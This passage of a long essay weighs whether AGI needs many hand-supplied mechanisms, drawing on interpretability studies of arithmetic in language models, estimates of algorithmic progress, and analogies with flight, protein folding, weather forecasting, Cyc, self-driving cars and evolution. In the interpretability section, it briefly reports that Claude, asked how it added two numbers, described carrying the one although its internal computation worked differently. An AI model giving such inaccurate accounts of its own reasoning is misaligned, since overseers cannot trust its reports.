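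A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the final position. Neurons in the later half of the network then produced the answer. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5 per cent of each layer, were enough. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these 3,200 neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to odd or even numbers, to remainders, or to patterns of digits.

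No single rule determines the answer, but their effects add up. As a simplified example, suppose one rule gives a point to numbers from 150 to 180, another to numbers ending in 8, and a third to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three points. The numbers 168 and 178 miss one because they leave the wrong remainder, and 188 misses one because it is too large. The model therefore answers 158 without borrowing from the tens column as a child would.

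To test this account, the experimenters silenced all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because other rules still contributed to the right answer. The experimenters also studied copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during its training and found that the rules accumulated gradually. At every stage they examined, silencing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

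Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics", which is close to Ramachandran's phrase for perception. Their finding supports the idea that a capable system may consist of many tricks, but it undermines the idea that somebody has to list them first, since the models could already subtract when the heuristics were catalogued. As in neuroscience, the number of tricks depends on how they are counted, since the same mechanism can be described as 3,200 neurons or as a handful of families of rules.

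In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. A review by the blogger ht0324, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compares part of the second pathway to a memorised multiplication table. A feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. If the first pathway narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described carrying the one, as schools teach. According to *Language model mysteries revealed* (2025), a summary of the work, such tracing methods capture only part of the computation inside a model.

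Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three small Llama models use separate heuristics for equations, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, and they usually followed the same kinds of rule. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. That is less remarkable than it sounds, because these neurons help produce the answer, so copying their activity partly copies the answer. But it does show that the failures did not come from a lack of suitable neurons.

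Like the recurrent networks that shared patterns across tasks, other trained models have learned parts that they reuse and combine. *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a small model that learned one addition circuit and used it for both plain numbers and variables that stood for numbers. Anthropic found that Claude uses some of the same features in English, French and Chinese. ht0324 reports that Anthropic's researchers could replace the language, the word, or the operation (asking for a synonym instead of an antonym), and the output changed accordingly.

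### Do the tricks work outside the training data?

Relying on a collection of heuristics could be a weakness. The subtraction method that children learn works for numbers of any length, whereas a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 is useless for numbers in the millions. Llama3-8B made mistakes even on the short problems that Nikankin and colleagues tested. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was weaker on the problems it got wrong, although slightly more neurons applied to those problems on average. The researchers had expected too few rules to apply. They concluded that improving models' mathematics might require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Naganna and colleagues also cite studies in which rewording a mathematical problem made models much less accurate.

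Networks can also learn a method that covers every case. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because 14 o'clock is 2 o'clock. A network can treat 9 as an angle of 270 degrees and 5 as 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To combine the angles, it can use this identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found this method in a network that generates images of the answers. For a long time during training, the network was right only on the examples it had seen. Then its accuracy on new problems rose sharply to nearly perfect. The result shows that gradient descent can go beyond memorising examples and learn a general rule. Clock arithmetic is a special case, though, because its answers repeat in a cycle, and the network was trained only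 on this task.

Which mechanism a network acquires can depend on small choices. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models of many kinds represent numbers with waves like those in the clock example. But when researchers trained models from scratch to add numbers that each occupied one token, several strategies worked, and the optimiser affected which one the models learned. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledged that their models also processed numbers up to about 999 as single tokens, which hides the digits that the school method needs. They gave the models only one step to answer, whereas a current model can write out a long subtraction column by column or run a short program.

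The heuristics are therefore a weakness in mental arithmetic, but we can infer little from them about what a whole system can do. Arithmetic is also unusual in having a general method that everyone knows, whereas nobody has one for judging whether an argument is sound or a colleague is annoyed. If Minsky was right, people also make these judgments with imperfect tricks, and a bag of heuristics would be a normal form of intelligence.

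### Many small inventions or a few large ones

Even if training finds the mechanisms, people might have to come up with a long series of inventions to make training good enough. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast such inventions had reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance. It had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months, for a 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period.

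In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025; figures here are from the 2026 revision), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the saving came from. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and undid one improvement at a time: the activation function (which sets how a neuron responds to its input), the way the network records word order, the normalisation, the optimiser, or the schedule for the size of training steps. Each time, they measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same error.

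Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two. Together with the change from an older type of network, they saved a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. The improvements overlap, so adding one reduces the savings from the others, which is a mild case of the interaction Clune worried about.

Other improvements save more as training runs get larger. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. A transformer relates the tokens of a passage to one another directly. Suppose that an LSTM's avoidable error falls with computation C as C^(−a), and a transformer's falls faster, as C^(−b). The factor by which the transformer reduces the computation needed is then proportional to

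C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b were 0.8, every tenfold increase in C would multiply the saving by about 1.6, and six such increases would multiply it by 16.

The other large source was a correction to how developers divided computation between model size and data. Advice from 2020, named after Jared Kaplan, was to increase model size much faster than data. In 2022 the developers of a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow at the same rate. Computation is roughly proportional to size multiplied by data, so a developer with four times as much computation should double each.

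The table gives Gundlach and colleagues' estimate at the computing levels of 2023. The savings multiply, so the shares are shares of their logarithms.

| Source of the saving, 2012 to 2023 | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

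So two changes account for 88 per cent. If this is right, much of the progress that looked like a stream of inventions came from running one very good invention on more and more computers. The transformer also moved away from the recurrent memory that makes an LSTM look like a textbook dynamical system, so the largest gain did not come from resembling neural dynamics more closely.

The estimate is fragile. The networks had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) objects to extrapolating from the experiments across about five orders of magnitude. In the invented example above, changing a/b from 0.8 to 0.75 would double the extra saving from 16 to 32. Gundlach and colleagues report, however, that the two large changes still make up most of the total if the gap between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. They don't know how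 many developers followed the 2020 advice. Their total is also smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5, which better data or many small inventions might explain.

Some evidence suggests that better data has contributed more than better training recipes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that paired published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement barely interacted, so teams could work on them separately. These models were also small, and the experimenters warn that small models benefit unusually strongly from carefully filtered text. They add that many inventions matter because they make huge training runs possible, a benefit that measuring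 efficiency at small scale misses.

All these studies concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out most of the later reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, and they measure savings in computation, which are not the same as new abilities. Still, none of them describes people supplying a mind's mechanisms one by one. The savings are concentrated in a few inventions, which complicates forecasts of both early and late AGI. One more idea as good as the transformer could bring AGI much closer, but if AGI needs such an idea, nobody can predict when it will arrive by extending a trend.

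### Learning on the job

Improving training data can look like a form of enumeration. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observed that companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if AI were close to learning as people do, because new employees pick up such skills at work. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) added that models had made no clear progress in learning from fewer examples, and that much of their improvement came from broader and better data.

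The best current version of the argument from a long list replaces the brain's many mechanisms with the economy's many skills. The worry is that AI will need millions of examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. But skills are easier to supply than mechanisms, because a company can pay people to demonstrate a job that nobody can explain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages will probably slow progress but probably won't stop it from accelerating.

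Continual learning would make much of that collecting unnecessary, but gradient descent improves performance on the current examples without protecting earlier knowledge. If the one-parameter network that learned to double is next trained to multiply by five, w moves to 5 and the network can no longer double. Large networks have room for both skills, but they still tend to overwrite old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Language models avoid it by keeping their parameters fixed after training. They can use new information in their input text, but it doesn't change the network.

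Researchers have had partial success with continual learning. Clune's group trained a network in which some neurons control how much the others learn, an idea borrowed from the brain's chemical signals. The network learned 600 simple tasks in sequence. In 2025 a group at MIT introduced SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training examples from a new passage and then updates its parameters. The model then answered 47 per cent of questions about the passages correctly without seeing them again, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passages alone. But it forgot earlier updates as new ones accumulated. Later that year, researchers at Google presented Hope, a design in which some parts update quickly while slower ones preserve older knowledge. It did well against other small language models. None of these experiments tested months of learning at a real job, so the critics'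 point about continual learning stands, though several groups now have working methods they can improve.

### Bodies and explicit dynamics

The other ability critics most often mention is controlling a body in real time. Brooks (2025) argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots cannot learn to use their hands from video because video leaves out touch. Dynamicists would add that a robot has to act while the world keeps moving, and that a large language model is slow.

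Engineers have dealt with the speed problem by joining a slow network to a fast one. In Helix, which the robotics company Figure announced in 2025, a network with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second. A much smaller network adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second, much as a digital governor can control an engine if it checks the flywheel often enough. The same year, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The companies reported these results themselves, the robots were slower and clumsier than people, and neither demonstration addresses Brooks's point about touch. But the results count against the claim that training cannot produce real-time control.

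Some researchers have built neural dynamics into the network itself. In the Continuous Thought Machine, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, each neuron has its own small network for processing its recent inputs, and the whole system runs through a series of internal steps before it answers. Its output depends on which neurons are active together. In simplified form, the synchronisation between neurons i and j is

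Sᵢⱼ = Σₜ zᵢ(t) zⱼ(t)

where zᵢ(t) is the activity of neuron i at step t. The sum is large if two neurons tend to be strongly active at the same steps. The machine learned to solve mazes, and it could use more steps on harder problems. Its designers said that they were not trying to beat the best existing systems. They specified only the general form of the dynamics, and training by backpropagation supplied the rest.

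Liquid neural networks have a longer record. Their inventors took inspiration from the worm *C. elegans* and described each neuron with a differential equation in which the neuron's speed of response depends on its input. In 2020 they reported that 19 such neurons could keep a car in its lane while a separate convolutional network processed the camera's images. They later founded Liquid AI, which in 2025 released a family of small language models called LFM2. An automated search helped choose the design by testing candidates for quality and for speed on ordinary devices. The resulting design uses short convolutions and a few attention layers, but not the differential equations.

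## Engineering cases in which nature had a complicated solution first

Liquid AI's founders started from a worm's neurons but ended up releasing models without them. Aircraft designers likewise began by imitating birds and succeeded with machines that don't flap their wings. Such cases are evidence about how long engineers take to match something complicated in nature, but people can pick cases to support either side. An optimist can cite aeroplanes, while a pessimist can cite nuclear fusion, which powers the sun but which no power station uses yet. Nobody has compiled a full list of such projects and how long each took, so the mix of quick and slow cases that comes to mind is a poor guide to the odds for AGI.

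Famous cases can still test particular premises. Flight helps test whether engineers must copy nature's mechanisms. Work on predicting protein structure and weather shows how trained models handle complicated natural systems. Of two notoriously slow projects, Cyc shows what happens when people write knowledge down by hand, and self-driving cars show what happens when rare situations combine.

### Bird muscle and aircraft engines

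In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo invents two characters, Shorty and Longs, who have the same argument about AI today and about flying machines in the late 1800s. Shorty thinks flight depends mainly on the power and weight of engines. Once an engine delivers as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, a flying machine should follow within a few years. Longs replies that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. In the AI version, Shorty's milestone is enough computing power to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

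Kokotajlo guessed that Shorty would have been right about flight, and then had an assistant collect figures for old engines. When graphed, the figures show that engines produced more power per kilogram over time, and that powered flight arrived at about the point where they matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. The muscle figure comes from one species of bird, and most of the steam figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, but he doubts that better data would change the picture much.

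Physics explains why the match is not just a coincidence. In level flight an aircraft of mass m and speed v needs an engine power of

P = mgv/(Rη)

where g is the strength of gravity, R is the ratio of lift to drag, and η is the fraction of the engine's power that the propellers turn into thrust. The following round numbers are approximately right for the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer: 340 kilograms with its pilot, 13 metres a second, R = 7 and η = 0.75. They give about 8.3 kilowatts, or 11 horsepower, and the engine produced about 12. That is 24 watts per kilogram of aircraft. Since the engine was about a quarter of the total weight, it had to deliver about 100 watts per kilogram of engine, which is in the range of bird muscle. Birds have to satisfy a similar equation with muscles that are also a modest fraction of their weight.

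The formula also shows that more power can make up for poor design. With R = 4 and η = 0.5, the same machine would need about 22 kilowatts, so an inventor with a worse design could still have flown once engines could supply that much. Kokotajlo expects computing power to make up for missing insight in AI in the same way. But nobody has a formula that relates a mind's abilities to its size and training, so Shorty's milestone for AI has much weaker support than his milestone for flight.

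It is unclear whether AI has reached that point. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague, though in later discussion he used a figure equivalent to about 10²⁴ operations for the whole training run. Google's language model PaLM passed that in 2022. But if size is measured against the brain's 100 trillion connections, AI is still far short, because the largest models of disclosed size have a few trillion parameters at most. So Shorty's "few years" may be nearly over or may not have begun.

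### Why evolution's designs look complicated

The main claim of Kokotajlo's essay is that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AGI needs a complicated design, because evolution would have made the brain complicated anyway. He writes that if a simple network ten times the size of his brain were enough for advanced AI, "my brain would still look the way it does".

He gives several reasons. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution does better to pack clever modules into a small one. Evolution also can't supply ten times the training data, because a childhood ten times as long gives an animal many more chances to die, so it builds in instincts. It is already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding small optimisations takes almost no extra effort. Much of the brain's machinery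 may also serve to steer an animal towards reproduction rather than to make it intelligent. The vomiting reflexes Byrnes mentions would be an example.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a simple design would be enough for general intelligence. They also think evolution would have produced a complicated brain with 95 per cent probability if so, and with certainty if not. Learning that the brain is complicated should then lower their estimate only from 40 per cent to about 39. A long list of biological details therefore barely changes the estimate.

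This is a good argument, but it applies only to complexity in general. Evidence about a particular property can be much more informative if the property is necessary and hard to obtain. Kokotajlo sets these two conditions for a sound appeal to the brain, and his example is learning from little data. Jobs such as managing a company or designing chips offer few examples, and an AI that learned them slowly would make expensive mistakes while its knowledge went out of date, so advanced AI probably needs to learn about as efficiently as people do. Researchers have worked on this for decades, and the trend suggests that larger networks will still fall short. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not yet accept it, because he had not checked its claims and because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight control would take decades. Patel's complaint that models still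 need so many examples supports the argument.

### What the Wright brothers had to solve

A powerful engine did not remove the obstacle of flight control. Samuel Langley, the Wrights' best-funded rival, had an engine of about 52 horsepower, more than four times as powerful as theirs and about as heavy. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

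The Wrights started with control. Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot of the 1890s, steered by shifting his body, and he died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights instead twisted the wings, which gave one side more lift and tilted the machine into a turn. But the side with more lift also had more drag, which swung the nose away from the turn. In 1902 they fitted a movable rudder and linked it by wires to the wing-twisting mechanism, so that the rudder moved with each twist and corrected the swing. By then they had also tested some 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel.

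The problem with the nose is a small example of coupling. The two Wright brothers solved it within about three years of taking up the subject, which fits Kokotajlo's claim that the remaining problems tend to get solved once the main one has been. However, they solved it on gliders, so better engines didn't make it easier. Kokotajlo is right that extra power simplifies the rest of the design in that it can make up for inefficient wings and propellers, but he is wrong about control, at least in the Wrights' case.

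Kokotajlo made a mistake of his own about control. To illustrate how simple an aircraft could be with engines 100 times as powerful, he described a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight slung low for stability. The low weight would not stabilize the craft, because the rotors' thrust tilts with the body. In a later review of his essay, he stood by the argument but wrote that this embarrassing mistake had made him take more seriously the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights.

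Readers of the essay also proposed cases with the opposite lesson, including fusion. Kokotajlo answered that a star is a simple design, so fusion's slow progress does not show that a complicated natural design is hard to match. The comparison is also unfair to engineers, because a reactor has to produce far more power per cubic metre than the sun's core, which releases only a few hundred watts. A self-replicating robot the size of a cell is a harder case for the essay's argument. Even with a machine that could put every atom in its place, people would still have to work out what to build, so better control over atoms, the obvious resource, might not help. Kokotajlo said he knew too little about nanotechnology to judge.

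He calls flight weak evidence for Shorty's milestone and would like someone to investigate whether flight is typical of attempts to match nature.

### Protein structures

Biologists spent half a century trying to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem that looked much like the one the slow-AGI argument describes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. By the early 1970s, experiments had shown that for many proteins the sequence of amino acids is enough to fix the shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence was hard because every part of the chain can attract or repel every other part. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a chain cannot find its shape by trying all the possibilities. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements, and trying ten trillion a second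 would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet real proteins often fold in less than a second.

From 1994, researchers tested their methods every two years in a competition called CASP by predicting protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. The usual score, GDT, averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The organisers regarded a score of about 90 out of 100 as comparable to laboratory measurement. For the hardest proteins, the best score stayed around 40 for a decade, until DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. At CASP14 in 2020, a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 over all of them.

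AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures without being given a list of the steps by which proteins fold. It learned from about 170,000 measured structures and from the sequences of related proteins in many species. The sequences help because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. AlphaFold's success also took human ingenuity, since its designers built in some knowledge that applies to all proteins. For instance, the network repeatedly compares the pairs within groups of three amino acids, because the distances from A to B and from B to C restrict the distance from A to C.

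AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the protein folds into it. It is much less reliable for proteins with no fixed shape, or for predicting how one mutation will destabilise a structure. It also depended on decades of laboratory work that produced exact answers to learn from. Much of the work an AGI would do has no such collection of checked answers.

The history of protein structure prediction supports forecasts of both slow and fast progress. The problem took about fifty years to solve, and anyone who predicted slow progress was right for most of that time. But in 2016, extending the trend in scores for the hardest proteins would have put the solution many decades away, when it actually came four years later.

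### Weather

The atmosphere is complex even by Landgrebe and Smith's demanding definition, yet forecasters had modelled it usefully for decades before anyone trained a neural network to do so. They divide the air into a grid, measure its state, and repeatedly use the equations of physics to calculate the state a few minutes later. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaces those equations with a learned rule, so it is a dynamical system trained to imitate the atmosphere, which is another. Its state consists of 227 numbers, such as temperatures and wind speeds, at each of about a million points. It predicts the next state from the two latest, which are six hours apart, then feeds the result back in until the forecast reaches ten days.

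GraphCast was more accurate than the best conventional forecast, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. It took less than a minute on one chip. ECMWF started running its own learned model operationally in February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20 per cent over physics-based models on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. In December 2025 the American weather agency, NOAA, introduced a learned ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. According to NOAA, it stays skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than the agency's conventional ensemble. Conventional forecasting had typically taken a decade to gain about a day of skill.

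None of this has removed the limit that chaos places on forecasting. Meteorologists estimate that detailed forecasts in the middle latitudes become useless after about two weeks, and that measuring the starting state ten times as accurately would add at most about five days. Learned models also tend to blur fine detail at long range. One model trained without any of the strongest hurricanes underestimated such storms, although it could apply what it had learned from strong hurricanes in one ocean to another. NOAA acknowledged that its first learned model predicted tropical cyclone intensity less accurately than the conventional one.

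The forecasts also depend on physics through their training data. GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of about forty years of weather, which ECMWF had produced by combining observations with a conventional model, using the model's equations to fill the gaps between measurements. Brain researchers have nothing equivalent, so GraphCast is better evidence that a network can learn complicated dynamics from good data than that it can learn them from patchy brain recordings.

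### Cyc

The most direct test of enumeration began in 1984, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down common sense. He thought AI programs failed outside their specialities because they lacked knowledge too obvious for anyone to mention, for example that dead people stay dead or that a cup of coffee should be carried upright. His team, first at a research consortium in Texas and later at the company Cycorp, entered this knowledge by hand in a logical language. Lenat expected the system, Cyc, to know enough by the mid-1990s to learn most of the rest by reading.

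In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In 2025 the writer Yuxi Liu estimated that it had grown to some 30 million assertions and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about 120 times as many entries as Lenat first planned, for about six times the work. Many of the entries are simple facts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but slow data entry clearly did not hold the project back. Even with far more entries than Lenat had thought sufficient, Cyc did not begin to learn by itself on a large scale.

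One reason is that pieces of common sense can contradict each other. "There are no vampires" is true, and "Dracula is a vampire" is true in the novel, but a single logical system that contains both is inconsistent. Cyc's builders therefore divided its knowledge into thousands of contexts, each internally consistent. They then had to tell Cyc which contexts were relevant to a question. Drawing conclusions from millions of assertions was also slow, so they added more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs.

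Cyc did find commercial uses, and people can inspect the reasons for its answers, which remains difficult with a language model. As a route to general intelligence, though, it is strong evidence that the third and fourth premises are right about enumeration: if engineers had to write everything down, AGI would take a very long time. Language models developed in the meantime are equally strong evidence that engineers don't have to. These models answer most everyday questions of the kind Cyc was meant for, although their builders didn't enter everyday facts by hand. Cyc took decades because of its method, as Sutton's bitter lesson would suggest.

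### Self-driving cars

Driving is a harder case for optimists, because engineers had money, data and trained networks, and still missed their predicted dates by years. In 2004, the best vehicle in a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA covered about 7 of the 142 miles. A year later, five vehicles completed a similar course, and in 2009 Google started a self-driving car project. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted that there would be a million robotaxis in 2020.

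Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so they cover that distance in roughly twenty minutes. By February 2026 Waymo was reporting more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in every car.

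The last part of the problem takes so long because unusual conditions can occur together. Suppose 100 such conditions, like a flooded lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, each occur independently on one trip in 1,000. Engineers can prepare for each one, but there are 4,950 possible pairs. A car will meet some pair on about one trip in 200, even though any particular pair occurs on only one trip in a million.

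Real incidents have had this form. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme the following year. In December 2025 a power cut disabled many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed junctions with dark lights thousands of times, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that a queue built up, and stationary cars blocked streets.

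Some of the delay in self-driving cars comes from proving that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to figures the research organisation RAND used in 2016. If a fleet has the same death rate r, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm). That chance falls below 5 per cent only after about 275 million miles, so a company whose cars had caused no deaths would need that much driving to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. An AGI that wrote reports would not have to meet this standard before anyone used it, though one that ran a power grid might.

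The history of self-driving cars supports the slow view over predictions extrapolated from a good demonstration, but it is much weaker evidence that artificial general intelligence will arrive after the mid-2040s. Google's project took eleven years to offer a public service and about sixteen to provide hundreds of thousands of rides a week. That was later than its founders predicted, but still within two decades.

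### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced birds, brains and eyes without foresight, and some people infer that deliberate engineering should succeed too. The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. By "before long" he meant within centuries. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see such an AI by 2040.

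Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions. In one, engineers simply rerun evolution on computers. The authors estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive in animals at any time. Simulating a simple neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second, so compressing a billion years of their activity into one year would take

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations a second

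The estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the model of a neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and Shulman and Bostrom found that even a century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would not close the gap. Engineers could need far less computation than evolution did, because much of natural selection acted on traits like immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so this version is useless for setting a date.

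In the other version, evolution's success is taken as a sign that the problem is not extremely hard, whatever method engineers use. That version requires a separate reason to trust engineers' ingenuity. Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, but the fact that it evolved on Earth is surprisingly weak evidence for that.

### Would we have found ourselves here anyway?

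Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves must live on one of those planets, so they will find that it evolved on theirs, however unlikely that was. This is an observation selection effect. Whether it cancels the evidence completely depends on a dispute about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss.

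If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so

P(heads) = (½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people. It makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning the number exactly offsets this, so the chances return to one half each.

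Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. This rescues the argument using almost no biological evidence. The same assumption also makes anyone who gives any chance to the universe containing infinitely many observers certain that it does. If we instead apply the self-sampling assumption to intelligent beings, our existence doesn't favour either easy or hard intelligence, so we need evidence beyond what every intelligent observer is bound to find.

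Convergent evolution suggests that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because we would be here to observe it even if only one line of descent had succeeded. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived more than 550 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

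Recent work suggests that these abilities did not all come from shared mechanisms. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a decades-long dispute over whether birds and mammals inherited their advanced brain regions from a common ancestor. Ikerbasque's *Birds have developed complex brains independently of mammals* reports two studies in Science that found bird and mammal brains develop differently and have different cell types, which points to separate origins. Cuttlefish lack a hippocampus, the structure mammals use to remember events, but *Time in mind* reports that they can recall where and in what circumstances they learned something. Evolution has therefore produced similar abilities from different mechanisms, which counts against the premise that engineers must rebuild the human ones.

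The same comparison can identify mechanisms that may be necessary. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that crows and parrots, with brains of at most 25 grams, match chimpanzees, with brains of about 400 grams, on some cognitive tests. It lists only four features, though each is broad, that birds and mammals evolved separately: many neurons that combine information, an area like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to the combining areas, and patterns of activity that support working memory. A feature that evolved twice is a better candidate for Kokotajlo's first condition than one that evolved once.

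Convergent evolution is incomplete evidence that human-level intelligence evolves easily. A crow's intelligence might be like a chess program's skill, impressive but impossible to extend to the human level. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises treating the neocortex, the bird's pallium and the octopus's vertical lobes as general-purpose computers that differ mainly in capacity. Neurons themselves evolved before these lineages separated, so their evolution may have depended on luck that convergence would not reveal. In a set of slides, Shulman reduces the possibilities to three: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have a nervous system unusually easy to extend. No other species has reached the human level, but that is weak evidence for the second possibility,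 because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

The timing of evolution provides another test. In a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983, life has to pass n "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of step m as

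tₘ = m tₕ/(n + 1)

where tₕ is how long the planet stays habitable. If people are the last step, arriving after 4.5 billion years of a habitable 5.5 billion, n comes to about 4 or 5. Allowing for slow changes such as the build-up of oxygen, Watson reduces the number to two or three. With so few steps spread over billions of years, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. That rules out a long series of lucky breaks between ape and human, although a single one could still be very hard to repeat.

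In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They propose that people arrived late because the Earth took that long to become suitable for them. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter. All eight earlier lists they surveyed include *Homo sapiens* as a hard step, and most include the origin of life and of cells with nuclei. An engineer can skip the last two because computers don't need cells.

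The selection effect therefore weakens the argument from evolution but does not refute it, and the remaining doubt is mainly about early neurons and the last step to human thought. Even resolving that doubt would not show how long artificial general intelligence will take to build. Intelligence could be "easy" to evolve in this sense and still take hundreds of millions of years, in which case engineers working a million times faster would need centuries.

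## How fast missing abilities have arrived in AI, and what forecasters expect

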